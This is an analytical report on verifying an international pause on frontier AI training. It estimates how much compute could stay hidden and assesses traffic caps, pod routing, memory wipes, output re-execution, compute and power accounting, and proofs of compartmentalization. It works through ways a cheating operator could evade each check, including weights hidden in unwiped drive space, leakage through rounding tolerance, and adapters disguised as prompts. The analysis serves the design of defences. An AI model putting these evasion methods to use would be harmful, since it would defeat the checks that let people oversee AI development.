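Estimates of unmonitored compute differ partly because they measure different things. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from 20.2 million AI chips, of which the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, the same share that Clymer assumes, but it is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster and does not show that one exists.

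Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. A facility with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single test of software, also by Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if the owner actively hides the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. Scher and colleagues consider sites above 100,000 hard to hide.

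A prover could also spread the learner over several sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centres can supply, so unusual power use would not reliably reveal them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that secret frontier-scale training on sites that each stay below the registration threshold would take tens of thousands of sites, which whistleblowers and inspectors would very probably expose. This conclusion applies to a network that does all the work itself. If a monitored cluster generated the rollouts and k were 4, the network would need a fifth as many chips for the same reinforcement learning run.

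Smuggling also indicates how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3 per cent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates had been sold worldwide by then, and about a third of China's computing power. China's government could declare the smuggled chips when it joined an agreement, and they would then no longer be hidden. If a country hid a third of its chips, it would need only k = 2 to train as fast as it could with all of them.

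The lowest estimates come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, an AI Futures Project scenario that assumes strong verification and recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. The optimistic end of the plan's 80 per cent confidence interval for the unmonitored share is reportedly 0.1 per cent. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world that has 200 million by early 2029.

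| Estimate | Share of the world's AI chips | Share of full-scale speed if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips unaccounted for (Koopmanschap and Barten) | About 5% | 25% |
| One actively hidden site (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 0.05–0.5% | 0.25–2.5% |
| Chips smuggled to China (Epoch AI), if all were hidden | 1.5–8% | 7–40% |
| Secret project in a branch of Plan A | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Plan A's optimistic bound | 0.1% | 0.5% |

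A small hidden share of chips can still support a lot of training. A tenth of a per cent of 20 million H100s is 20,000. At the speed MIRI's draft assumes, those chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a whole training run in about 14 hours without outside help. An inspector can use the hidden share to estimate how far a secret project would lag behind unrestricted development, but needs the number of chips to judge whether the project could exceed a fixed limit.

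### Why post-training gains more than pre-training

A monitored cluster can contribute much less to pre-training, because most of the text already exists and the hidden learner has to compute the gradients itself. Even if the cluster wrote all the text, it would save little time when the new model was much larger than the one writing. Lucid considers a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of the one its racks are meant to serve. One rack could train the larger model on about 12,000 tokens a second, while a rack serving the smaller model writes 100,000. Writing the text would therefore take 12 per cent as long as training on it, so k is 0.12 and outside generation makes the learner at most 1.12 times as fast. This calculation doesn't account for better data, which might reduce the number of tokens needed, but a hidden site would still have to supply almost all the computation.

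If a pause is mainly aimed at new, larger models, regulators can therefore treat rollouts and synthetic data from permitted clusters as a secondary problem and concentrate on finding hidden chips. If it is also meant to prevent existing models from gaining abilities, they have to count generation towards the training limit wherever it happens. Few proposals are precise about this. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, of which four set limits in operations, from 10^24 to 10^27 for a whole training run. Only MIRI's draft adds a numerical limit for post-training. One of the others would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable, however little computation it takes.

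Enforcers of such a pause also have to divide their effort between checking known clusters and searching for hidden ones. If k is 4, perfect checks on every monitored cluster would make a secret reinforcement learning run five times slower, whereas reducing the hidden share from 5 to 0.1 per cent would make it 50 times slower. Checks on the clusters become more valuable as tasks get harder and k rises. For a dataset the size of R1's, the search for hidden chips would have to find groups as small as 16 to make a difference, so intervening where the text leaves the monitored cluster is more promising.

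## Limiting traffic and stored data

A verifier can limit how much data crosses a cluster's boundary without reading any of it. Gradients and new weights are large, while prompts and answers are small, so a limit between the two should hamper training without affecting customers. Memory wipes limit what the chips can keep from one period to the next. Neither measure requires the prover to reveal its weights or its customers' text, so rivals could accept them more easily than most other checks. But both restrict only the amount of data, and some of the data most useful to a hidden training run is small.

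### Removing the fast links

Racks of AI chips usually connect to two networks. The backend network carries gradients between racks during training, and sometimes the working data of requests in progress. The frontend network carries prompts, answers and occasionally a model for the chips to load. Under the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, operators would physically remove the backend network. Honest operators would have to rewrite some of their serving software so that a request's working data stays within one rack, or keep fast links only within groups of a few racks.

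Removing the backend achieves little by itself. By rough estimates, the backend can carry about 4 terabytes per second per rack and the frontend about 1. For a model with a trillion weights, a gradient at 8 bits per number is one terabyte. Sending it over the frontend could take about a second, while the training step that produced it might take ten seconds. The verifier therefore has to cap the frontend's bandwidth too.

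Equipment for limiting traffic is fairly cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the cost of a related device, a tap that copies traffic for later inspection. Fitting taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, while taps on its much heavier internal traffic would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

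RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes much stricter isolation, in buildings with rigid internal partitions and one-way data links. The design is meant to protect weights from theft. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, since its limited connectivity makes it unsuitable for general use.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the traffic gap on real chips. They connected two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100s (the generation before the H100), by a 100-gigabit link and ran a small program on each server to measure the traffic between them. Training runs on models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights produced 1 to 3 gigabytes per second, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second.

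Sarbakysh and Moskvin settled on a limit of 1 megabyte per second. One of the training runs moved over 10 terabytes, which would take almost four months at that rate. Text requests stayed far below the limit. Image generation came closest, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second at one request every two seconds, so a busier image service would need a higher limit. Video needed less because the chips spent longer computing each clip. Loading a model exceeded the limit, so they suggest allowing rare bursts or having a server that the verifier trusts check the weights before passing them on.

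In a test of DiLoCo, each server trained its own copy of the model and exchanged changes only every 500 steps, which cut the data sent from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges caused traffic spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off an alert.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not run DiLoCo under the hard limit, which would have spread its traffic spikes into a slow, steady flow. Sending DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second would take 28 hours, while the ordinary run sent 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second in roughly an hour and a half. The limit might have made this small run about 20 times slower, or less if the servers had compressed what they sent.

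Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test their prototype on reinforcement learning or adapters, the most relevant cases here, and they warn that the limits may not work against either. Their models fitted on one or two chips. Companies often spread a model over dozens, which could increase honest traffic. The counting program also ran on the prover's own servers, where the prover could easily falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point to a parallel prototype by the company Amodo Design that puts the limiter on separate network processors.

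### Pods and random routing

Lucid Computing, which is developing a product of this kind, has published a more elaborate design. Operators divide the cluster into pods, each just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. In Lucid's example, a pod is the 72-chip rack described earlier, with 30.5 terabytes of fast memory. A device on each pod's outside link limits traffic to 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router sends each incoming request to a random pod in a group of at least 100, and pods cannot contact one another directly.

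Suppose a prover tries to use these pods to train a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion weights. Training needs much more memory than inference, at least 8 bytes per weight on Lucid's assumptions, or 480 terabytes in all. The prover has to spread one copy of the model over 16 pods, each holding a stage of consecutive layers. The activations for each token then cross 15 boundaries on the way up and 15 on the way back. Each time, they have to reach a pod that holds the right stage, and the router picks one only once in 16 attempts. Lucid's lower bound is

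slowdown = (tokens per second without limits × crossings per token × bytes per crossing) / (cap × share of pods that can use the data)

Without limits, a pod would train on 12,000 tokens per second, and each token's activations are 32 kilobytes. The slowdown is therefore 12,000 × 30 × 32,000 / (125 million × 1/16), or about 1,500. If the prover can compress the activations to a quarter of their size, the slowdown falls to about 370. Lucid gives a floor of about 350. Ten thousand pods, with 720,000 chips in total, would then need around four years for a run that 440 unrestricted pods could finish in three months.

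If the floor on the slowdown holds, it is high enough for most purposes. With 95 per cent of all chips in such pods, a 350-fold slowdown would reduce their combined contribution to that of about 0.3 per cent of the chips, far less than a hidden 5 per cent would contribute.

The number is uncertain because, like Lucid's token rates, it comes from an AI tool's analysis for the vendor, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. Lucid also notes that if the operator can choose which pods sit behind which router, it can fill a whole group with pods that hold the same stage. Random routing then no longer hinders the prover, and the floor drops to about 25. To prevent this, Lucid proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

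The design also does not cover training that fits inside one pod, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of many existing models. At 8 bytes per weight, a pod's fast memory has room to train a model with up to 3.8 trillion weights. At the speed Lucid assumes, one pod would take four days to reach 10^23 operations, the post-training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and 40 days to reach 10^24. No cap on outside traffic would slow this training until the prover wanted to take the result out.

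The limits would burden honest operators mainly with inconvenience and extra computing time. A pod may only receive requests and return answers, so an AI agent's web searches and programs have to run elsewhere, with each result coming back as a new request. That request will usually reach a different pod, which has none of the conversation's working data and must read the whole text again. If an agent works in 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each, the chips read 100,000 tokens in total with stored working data and 2.55 million without it. Lucid says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

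### What each cap lets through

Proposed caps differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Clymer proposes the lowest, 100 kilobytes per second per rack. His estimate starts from Google, which has about 3 million H100-equivalents and processes 480 trillion tokens a month. At 100 H100-equivalents per rack, that is 16 billion tokens per rack per month, or about 6,200 per second. Compressed to two bytes each, these tokens need only 12 kilobytes per second. The average includes chips that were idle or training, so a busy rack would need more.

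The table below compares four caps for a model with a trillion weights. Its figures for compressed updates assume that the compression ratio Miahi and Belilovsky measured on a model with 7 billion weights also holds for much larger models. The adapter has rank 16 and uses the 0.4 per cent ratio given earlier.

| Cap per rack or pod | Tokens that can leave per second, at 2 bytes each | Time to bring in the full model at 8 bits (1 TB) | Time to bring in one compressed update (15 GB) | Time to bring in an adapter (8 GB) |
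|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 50,000 | 116 days | 42 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 500,000 | 11.6 days | 4.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 MB/s | 5 million | 28 hours | 25 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 125 MB/s | 62.5 million | 2.2 hours | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

At Lucid's rate of 100,000 tokens per second for one pod, a cap of 1 megabyte per second would be five times what is needed to send out all the text, so it would never limit rollouts or synthetic data. Even the lowest cap would let out half the text, or 50,000 tokens per second. At that rate, one rack could send out 4.3 billion tokens in a day, slightly more than the assumed size of the dataset DeepSeek collected from R1.

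A verifier can't lower the cap far enough to stop a cluster from generating training data with its declared model while still allowing inference, because rollouts and synthetic text have the same form as the answers customers pay for.

Caps are effective against methods that send a lot of data. A full gradient for this model, at 8 bits per number, takes as long to send as the full model takes to receive, and ordinary training needs a new gradient every few seconds. Under the 1-megabyte cap, a prover could send activations from frozen lower layers, at 14 kilobytes per token, for about 70 tokens per second, or probabilities over the whole vocabulary for only four. But a list of the 20 most likely tokens is small enough to send for 10,000 tokens per second, and a single probability per token is as easy to send as text. Evolution strategies that exchange only seeds and scores would fit under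 every cap in the table.

### Images, video and new weights coming in

A long reinforcement learning run needs newer weights than those of the declared model, so the cap on incoming traffic matters more to this route than the cap on outgoing traffic. The table suggests that at 1 megabyte per second, a prover could refresh the weights every few hours, as in Clymer's scenario, by using compressed updates or an adapter. Updates that cover several training steps would be somewhat larger. At 10 megabytes per second, the prover could refresh the generators about as often as INTELLECT-2 did.

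Random routing offers little protection here because every pod that generates rollouts can use the same new weights. It is more of an obstacle to training a model divided among pods, where each delivery is useful to only a few of them.

A low cap on incoming data would therefore be valuable, but images make it difficult. Lucid estimates that a fully occupied pod takes in 5 to 6 megabytes per second of text, including overheads and conversations that customers must resend because of random routing. An image takes up 50 to 150 bytes for each token the model reads from it, so a pod that handles mostly images could need 30 to 60 megabytes per second. This is the main reason Lucid's cap is as high as 125 megabytes per second. Models that operate computers from screenshots, or robots from video, would raise the requirement further.

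At 60 megabytes per second, a 15-gigabyte update takes about four minutes to arrive, compared with 42 minutes at 6. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend matching the limits closely to the cluster's workload. A verifier could go further by confining images and video to designated pods and keeping a tight incoming cap on the rest. Even the designated pods can have a low outgoing cap if they answer in text. Lucid allows 1 to 2 megabytes per second for text output.

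Companies that host adapters for customers also need a legitimate way to load them. If registered adapters came in through the same checked channel as registered models, the verifier wouldn't have to leave room for them under the ordinary cap. An unregistered adapter would then have to arrive disguised as prompts, and the verifier couldn't detect it from traffic volume alone if the total stayed under the cap.

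### Training that seldom communicates

A prover could also train an undeclared model on the monitored pods, using methods like DiLoCo to cut the traffic between them. Lucid's floor of 350 assumes a model too large for one pod. A trillion-weight model would fit in one, so the pods would only have to exchange occasional updates.

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained as 20 parallel copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. Compression made each update 146 times smaller than it would have been at four bytes per weight. With the same compression, an update for a trillion weights would be 27 gigabytes. If each step takes ten seconds, a pod computes for five minutes between exchanges. Sending the update then takes 46 minutes at 10 megabytes per second, which makes training about ten times slower. At 1 megabyte per second, it takes 7.6 hours, and training is about 90 times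 slower.

At Lucid's 125 megabytes per second, sending takes less than four minutes, and the pod could send while computing the next steps. Lucid says its router and cap prevent smaller training runs from using several pods efficiently. That claim looks doubtful for a model of this size, although the calculation covers only what one pod sends. The combined update it must receive could be several times larger.

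There is still little evidence that such methods work at the frontier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, matched ordinary training in a controlled test with a 2-billion-weight model and 16 copies. Nobody has published such a comparison for Covenant-72B, and a frontier cluster might need thousands of copies, whereas Covenant used 20. But a verifier setting a cap today has to allow for improvements over the years a pause might last.

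### Wiping memory and reloading registered weights

In a memory wipe, the prover overwrites everything the chips and their servers hold, proves it has done so, and loads only registered models and software. Unlike an unchanged-weights attestation, a complete wipe would show that no undeclared model was elsewhere in memory at that moment. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats checks on memory as an optional addition to recording network traffic.

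Wipes work best with a cap on traffic, because the cap slows the prover in restoring what was wiped. Suppose the verifier wipes each pod once a day, and one pod is training or running an undeclared trillion-weight model. At 10 megabytes per second, fetching the model again takes 28 hours, so the next wipe comes before it has fully arrived. At 125 megabytes per second, fetching takes 2.2 hours, and the prover loses less than a tenth of the day.

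Wipes also make compressed updates less useful, because after a wipe the pod no longer has the previous version to apply them to. The prover has to send all the differences between the registered weights and the learner's latest ones, and their number grows as training continues. An adapter avoids this problem, and at 10 megabytes per second the prover could resend it in 13 minutes. Wipes don't stop the pod from generating rollouts or synthetic data with the declared model, because the reload restores the weights that produce them.

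Clymer would like the verifier to wipe memory every few minutes. He considers a prover that divides its model into separately trained parts of about 3 gigabytes, each small enough for one rack. At 100 kilobytes per second, a part takes a little over eight hours to arrive. If the verifier wiped memory every minute, at most 6 megabytes could arrive between wipes, and Clymer knows of no model near the frontier that has been divided into parts that small. He adds that each wipe must be thorough, because a compact model of 1 gigabyte would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the memory of 100 recent chips.

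Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* (2026) reports a first attempt. The verifier sends the prover a seed, from which the prover computes numbers called labels until they fill the memory. Each label depends on earlier ones:

label of n = hash(n, labels that n depends on)

The verifier then asks for the labels at random locations and allows very little time for the answer. A prover that kept its own data in some of those locations would have to recompute the missing labels, which is designed to take longer than the time allowed. Amodo Design assumed one millisecond per answer, in which its processor could compute 40,900 hashes, and chose labels that would take at least 65,536 hashes to reconstruct. The prover must overwrite all the memory at the same time, since it could otherwise move its data from one device to another ahead of the wipe.

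Amodo Design estimates from tests on a server with H200 chips that wiping the working memory of a newer GB200 tray, one of the units in a rack, would take 43 minutes. Wiping storage takes much longer. A 1-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full, and took roughly an hour and a half. Amodo Design scaled this up to about 24 hours for 15 terabytes. Both GB200 figures are extrapolations, and writing to several drives in parallel might shorten the storage time.

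A full wipe would still miss the memory that holds the drivers and the wiping program itself, as well as spare capacity in the drives that the operating system can't normally reach. By one reading of Amodo Design's inventory, the unwiped storage could exceed 100 terabytes in a rack, enough for about 100 models with a trillion weights each. The prover would have to modify the drives' internal software to use the spare capacity, which is realistic if the prover is a government.

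Moving the drives out of the racks would remove both problems. The racks would then contain only fast memory, and after each wipe they could reload registered models over a fast link from storage that the verifier has checked. Amodo Design plans to study such layouts, along with parallel writing and wipes that cover part of a system at a time. It also hopes to reduce the memory its software leaves unwiped to less than 1 gigabyte. If the 43-minute estimate holds for a whole rack, one wipe a day would take 3 per cent of the chips' time, and one every eight hours would take about 9 per cent. Clymer wants wipes every few minutes, which would require each wipe to finish in seconds.

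## Recomputing outputs and accounting for the hardware's time

Caps and wipes don't distinguish between small files, so text from an undeclared model can leave a cluster as easily as text from the declared one. The verifier can tell them apart by re-execution, which means running a sample of recorded requests again on the declared model. Re-execution covers only recorded work, so the verifier also needs to know what the chips did with the rest of their time.

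### From recorded traffic to a verdict

MIRI's system overview, a working draft for an agreement between rival states, describes the procedure in most detail. It has five steps:

1. Network taps on every link between the monitored servers and the outside copy the traffic and hash it in groups of packets. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic and can write a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each request.
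2. The verifier picks hashes at random, perhaps months later, and asks for the data behind them.
3. The prover feeds the data into a sealed-off set of computers inside its own facility. They check the data against the hashes, reassemble the request and run it on the declared model.
4. The computers compare the new output with the recorded one.
5. If the outputs differ, the parties investigate.

The prover can't rewrite the record afterwards, because it would need to find different data with the same hash. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a prover that cheats today has to anticipate future tests.

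So that neither side has to trust the other's chips, MIRI proposes doing the reruns on at least three separate groups of computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. A result leaves only if all the groups agree. Within each group, a small, simple device sends the request to fast AI chips but withholds the recorded answer, so compromised chips can't pass the check by repeating it.

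This arrangement puts the prover's weights and its customers' text on computers that the verifier controls. MIRI allows practically no leakage from these computers, since even a few bits could matter. The sealed-off part might be as small as three racks, which makes strict guarding affordable. MIRI would like the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

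A prover that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different output is harder to interpret. The prover may have run another model, but it may also have recorded the wrong settings, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory. False alarms will soon wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but the check won't deter cheating if the prover can explain every mismatch as a malfunction. MIRI therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical errors beforehand and to agree on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either malfunction or malice.

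### How many requests to check

If a fraction f of the recorded outputs didn't come from the declared model, and the verifier reruns n of them at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000, the chance is about 95 per cent.

| Requests checked | If 1% of outputs are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
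| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of requests, so a huge cluster needs no more checks than a small one to find the same percentage of cheating. However, a small percentage of a huge cluster's output is still a lot of text. In MIRI's example, a group of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of those is 17 million.

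A learner could use far fewer. At 4,096 answers every half hour, as in INTELLECT-2, a training run uses about 200,000 answers a day, or 0.0012 per cent of that traffic. With 3,000 checks a day, the verifier would have a 3.4 per cent chance of finding one of these answers each day and a 65 per cent chance over a month. With 100,000 checks a day, the daily chance rises to 69 per cent. That is still one request in 170,000, so a verifier who worries about small runs could check a much larger sample than the usual example suggests. Larger runs would be easier to catch. If a prover devoted a tenth of the cluster's output to an undeclared model, 50 checks would have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding it.

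### Why honest reruns differ

Chips round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator has divided the model and the number of requests in the batch.

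Most of these rounding differences don't change the text. Software picks each token using random numbers computed from a seed. In one common method, it adds a random number to each token's log probability and takes the token with the highest total. Anyone with the same seed and the same probabilities gets the same token. But if the two highest totals are 1.842 and 1.841, a rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the two texts may diverge from there.

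In the rerun, the verifier feeds the whole recorded answer through the model instead of generating it again. It checks, token by token, whether the model could have picked that token given the text before it. This is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the answer. The check accepts a token that scored below the top one if rounding could explain the gap. When two tokens are that close, either is acceptable, and the verifier can't tell whether rounding or the prover determined which one appears. The outputs can therefore carry some information that the rerun doesn't explain.

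In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a check meant to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers, using models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, the check reduced the information that outputs could secretly carry to under 0.5 per cent of what they could carry without it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* converts this to about 0.1 bits per token, because a free choice from that model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens carries about 17 bits. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second could leak about 40 megabits, or 5 megabytes, per second.

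The false-alarm rate for this result is unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 per cent in their abstract and as 0.01 per cent in their introduction. If the rate applies to each check, a verifier who makes 3,000 checks would get up to about 30 false alarms at the first rate and usually none at the second.

Karvonen and colleagues developed the same scoring method in parallel, called it DiFR, and measured how well it detects a changed model. Rinberg and colleagues report that DiFR can use 300 output tokens to distinguish a model from a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits, almost without error. A second version also compares short summaries of the model's activations and needs as few as two tokens. An unrelated undeclared model would differ from the declared model much more than a rounded copy does. A copy of the declared model after a few reinforcement learning updates might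 differ less and so be harder to detect, but at that stage the declared model's own rollouts would be almost as useful to the learner.

Some older checks compare only activations or probabilities. They show only that the declared model can process the text, which is true of any text. A prover could take an answer from another model, run it through the declared one afterwards and record matching values. Checking the answer against the seed detects this substitution.

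Bit-for-bit reproduction would remove most of the tolerance. MIRI argues that the operator only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the batch size changes while the cluster is serving. A rerun can then add the numbers in the original order, even on other hardware. So far MIRI has shown this for a model with 4 billion weights, using software not optimised for speed. Operators can also use programs that always add in the same order. DeepSeek has published such programs and reports little loss of speed, while the American company Thinking Machines puts the loss at about 5 per cent.

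Other ways to hide information in the output carry much less. For example, an operator could cut some answers off at chosen points and blame failing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that, at normal failure rates, this would carry about 1 kilobit a day for 200,000 chips. The design doesn't limit information hidden in incoming requests, which are free text, so a verifier who wants to keep new weights out still needs the cap on incoming data.

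### Accounting for time and memory

Rerunning recorded requests can't reveal work whose results haven't left the cluster. If half the chips spent a month training an undeclared model, the recorded requests would all pass until the prover tried to send the model out. Compute accounting addresses this by checking that the declared work takes up nearly all of the hardware's capacity.

The verifier reruns the sampled requests, measures the chip time they take, scales this up to all the declared requests and compares the total with the chip time available. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours available a day. If the declared requests need 21,600 of those, a tenth of the capacity is unexplained, equivalent to 100 chips running all day.

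Honest operators also have unexplained time, because demand falls at night and they keep chips in reserve. The verifier could have them switch idle chips off or run filler work on them that it can check (proof of work). The same request can also take more or less chip time depending on how the operator serves it. An operator who processed requests in large batches but declared small ones would make the work appear to take more chip time than it did. Exact reruns help here too, because the rounding in an output depends on the batch size, the software and how the model is divided. A rerun that matches to the last bit confirms these settings, and the verifier can estimate the time from them.

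Proof of memory works on the same principle but accounts for the hardware's memory instead of its time. The verifier sets timed challenges, as in a memory wipe, but asks for pieces of the data that the server claims to hold. MIRI gives about 100 nanoseconds for reading a server's own memory, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for fetching the data from another server. If the declared weights, the working data for current requests and some random filler take up nearly all the memory, they leave little room for a second model. MIRI knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

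The remaining room depends on the size of the machine. Five per cent of the memory in a server with eight H100s is 32 gigabytes, too little for a frontier model. In the 72-chip rack in Lucid Computing's example, it is 1.5 terabytes, enough to hold a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight and leave half a terabyte for requests in progress. On large racks, an error of this size would therefore mainly limit how many requests an undeclared model could handle at once.

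### Clymer's three thresholds

Clymer, who described the scenario with 95 per cent of the chips monitored, has proposed three standards. He thinks that meeting any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- Proof of work or proof of memory accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation.
- The verifier wipes memory every few minutes.
- Recomputation reduces the unexplained part of the output to less than 0.01 per cent.

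Clymer bases the first figure on his estimate of the hidden chips. He expects a prover to gain little from misusing another 5 per cent, although by the bound given earlier this could almost double the learner's speed. The third figure comes from the experiments with discarding rollouts, in which training began to suffer when the learner kept one rollout in 16. A leak of 0.01 per cent would force the learner to keep one in 10,000. Rinberg and colleagues' result of under 0.5 per cent may be up to 50 times this threshold, so the verifier would need nearly exact reruns.

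Clymer first wrote that he knew of no prototype that met any of the three, and that it was an open question whether anyone could develop one quickly. In a later note, he thought that developing the measures at short notice was feasible and expected prototypes of some of them within months. He thought proof of memory and recomputation would probably work. He estimated that prover developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that get around the measures, unless AI systems were by then doing much of the research.

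These thresholds apply to a prover who generates rollouts with an undeclared model. Under the first, the declared model's work counts as explained, whatever its purpose, and the third does not limit text that the declared model generated.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable could help account for the chips' work. It is hard to tamper with from inside the machine and reveals nothing about weights or customers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how much computation an operator could hide from such a meter.

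The energy per operation varies widely. On an NVIDIA A100, multiplying 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the numbers themselves. A prover can run the declared work at the cheap end, while the verifier has to allow for the expensive end. The difference pays for hidden work, which may use a still cheaper format. Kimpson and colleagues express the largest amount of hidden work, β, as a share of the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared format:

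β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation. r_hidden is the energy per hidden operation, and γ is how many times faster the hidden format runs. b covers uncertainty about the power the machine draws regardless of its work. The first expression limits hidden work by energy, and the second by the machine's spare time.

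For hidden work with 8-bit numbers, r_hidden is 0.51 picojoules, γ is 2 and b is about 0.26. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where the energy limit (0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26) and the time limit (0.58 × 2) are both about 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out an amount of hidden work greater than all the work the machine could do if it ran only declared work at full speed.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, because it assumes that every condition is as favourable to the prover as possible at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues also built a real example in which a run with hidden work drew the same energy as an honest one. The hidden work used 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

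More information lowers the bound:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The power drawn and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the chip's clock speed and memory use, and the energy the declared work takes when rerun | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model layers they measured | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

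The second row depends on seeing the clock speed, which no verifier can yet do reliably. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work lowers the bound only to about 1. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about what the prover is hiding, and even with all of these assumptions, the bound is slightly above the 5 per cent that Clymer would tolerate.

Kimpson and colleagues measured a single type of chip, using its built-in energy counter instead of an external meter, and did not extend the bound to a whole data centre. They suggest combining power readings with other measurements, such as clock speed picked up by an antenna. Total energy also doesn't indicate what kind of work the chips did. On this evidence, a power meter can support compute accounting but not replace it.

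### Bounds on each piece of work

Re-execution on computers that the verifier trusts puts the prover's code and data at some risk. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) offers a way to rule out training while revealing less. It defines a property that inference is supposed to have naturally and frontier training necessarily lacks.

A workload is compartmentalized if its traffic divides into pairs of inputs and outputs, and the prover can recompute each output from that pair's input and a frozen copy of the weights and code. Limits apply to the size of each input, the size of each output and the amount of computation between them. The verifier checks hashes and sizes and doesn't need to read the code.

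Inference outputs are easy to recompute. A request with a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, and answering it takes a modest amount of computation. To recompute the result of a training run on a trillion tokens, the prover would need about a million times as much data and at least a million times as much computation. Splitting the run into small steps doesn't help, because each step starts from the state left by the previous one. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that state is 10 to 20 terabytes, several million times the size of the request. The gap between inference and training would remain large even if future algorithms became much more efficient.

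According to the paper's abstract, a data centre can't pass the protocols while performing a frontier training run. This claim doesn't extend to a data centre that helps a run elsewhere by ordinary inference. An INTELLECT-2 rollout is an answer of about 24 kilobytes to a short prompt, and the generator needs only that prompt to write it. A page of synthetic text is equally self-contained. Both meet all three limits, as they must if the protocols are to allow ordinary inference.

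The limits do restrict a generator that needs new weights. For a trillion-weight model, a compressed update of 15 gigabytes is 7,500 times the size of the million-token request, and an 8-gigabyte adapter is 4,000 times its size. If the verifier let the prover freeze a new copy of the model whenever it liked, the prover could avoid the limits by putting the new weights into that copy. An unchanged-weights attestation helps by showing that the frozen copy is and remains the registered model. The limits are less certain to stop evolution strategies, whose updates take only a few hundred bytes to describe, but published runs of these methods are far below frontier scale.

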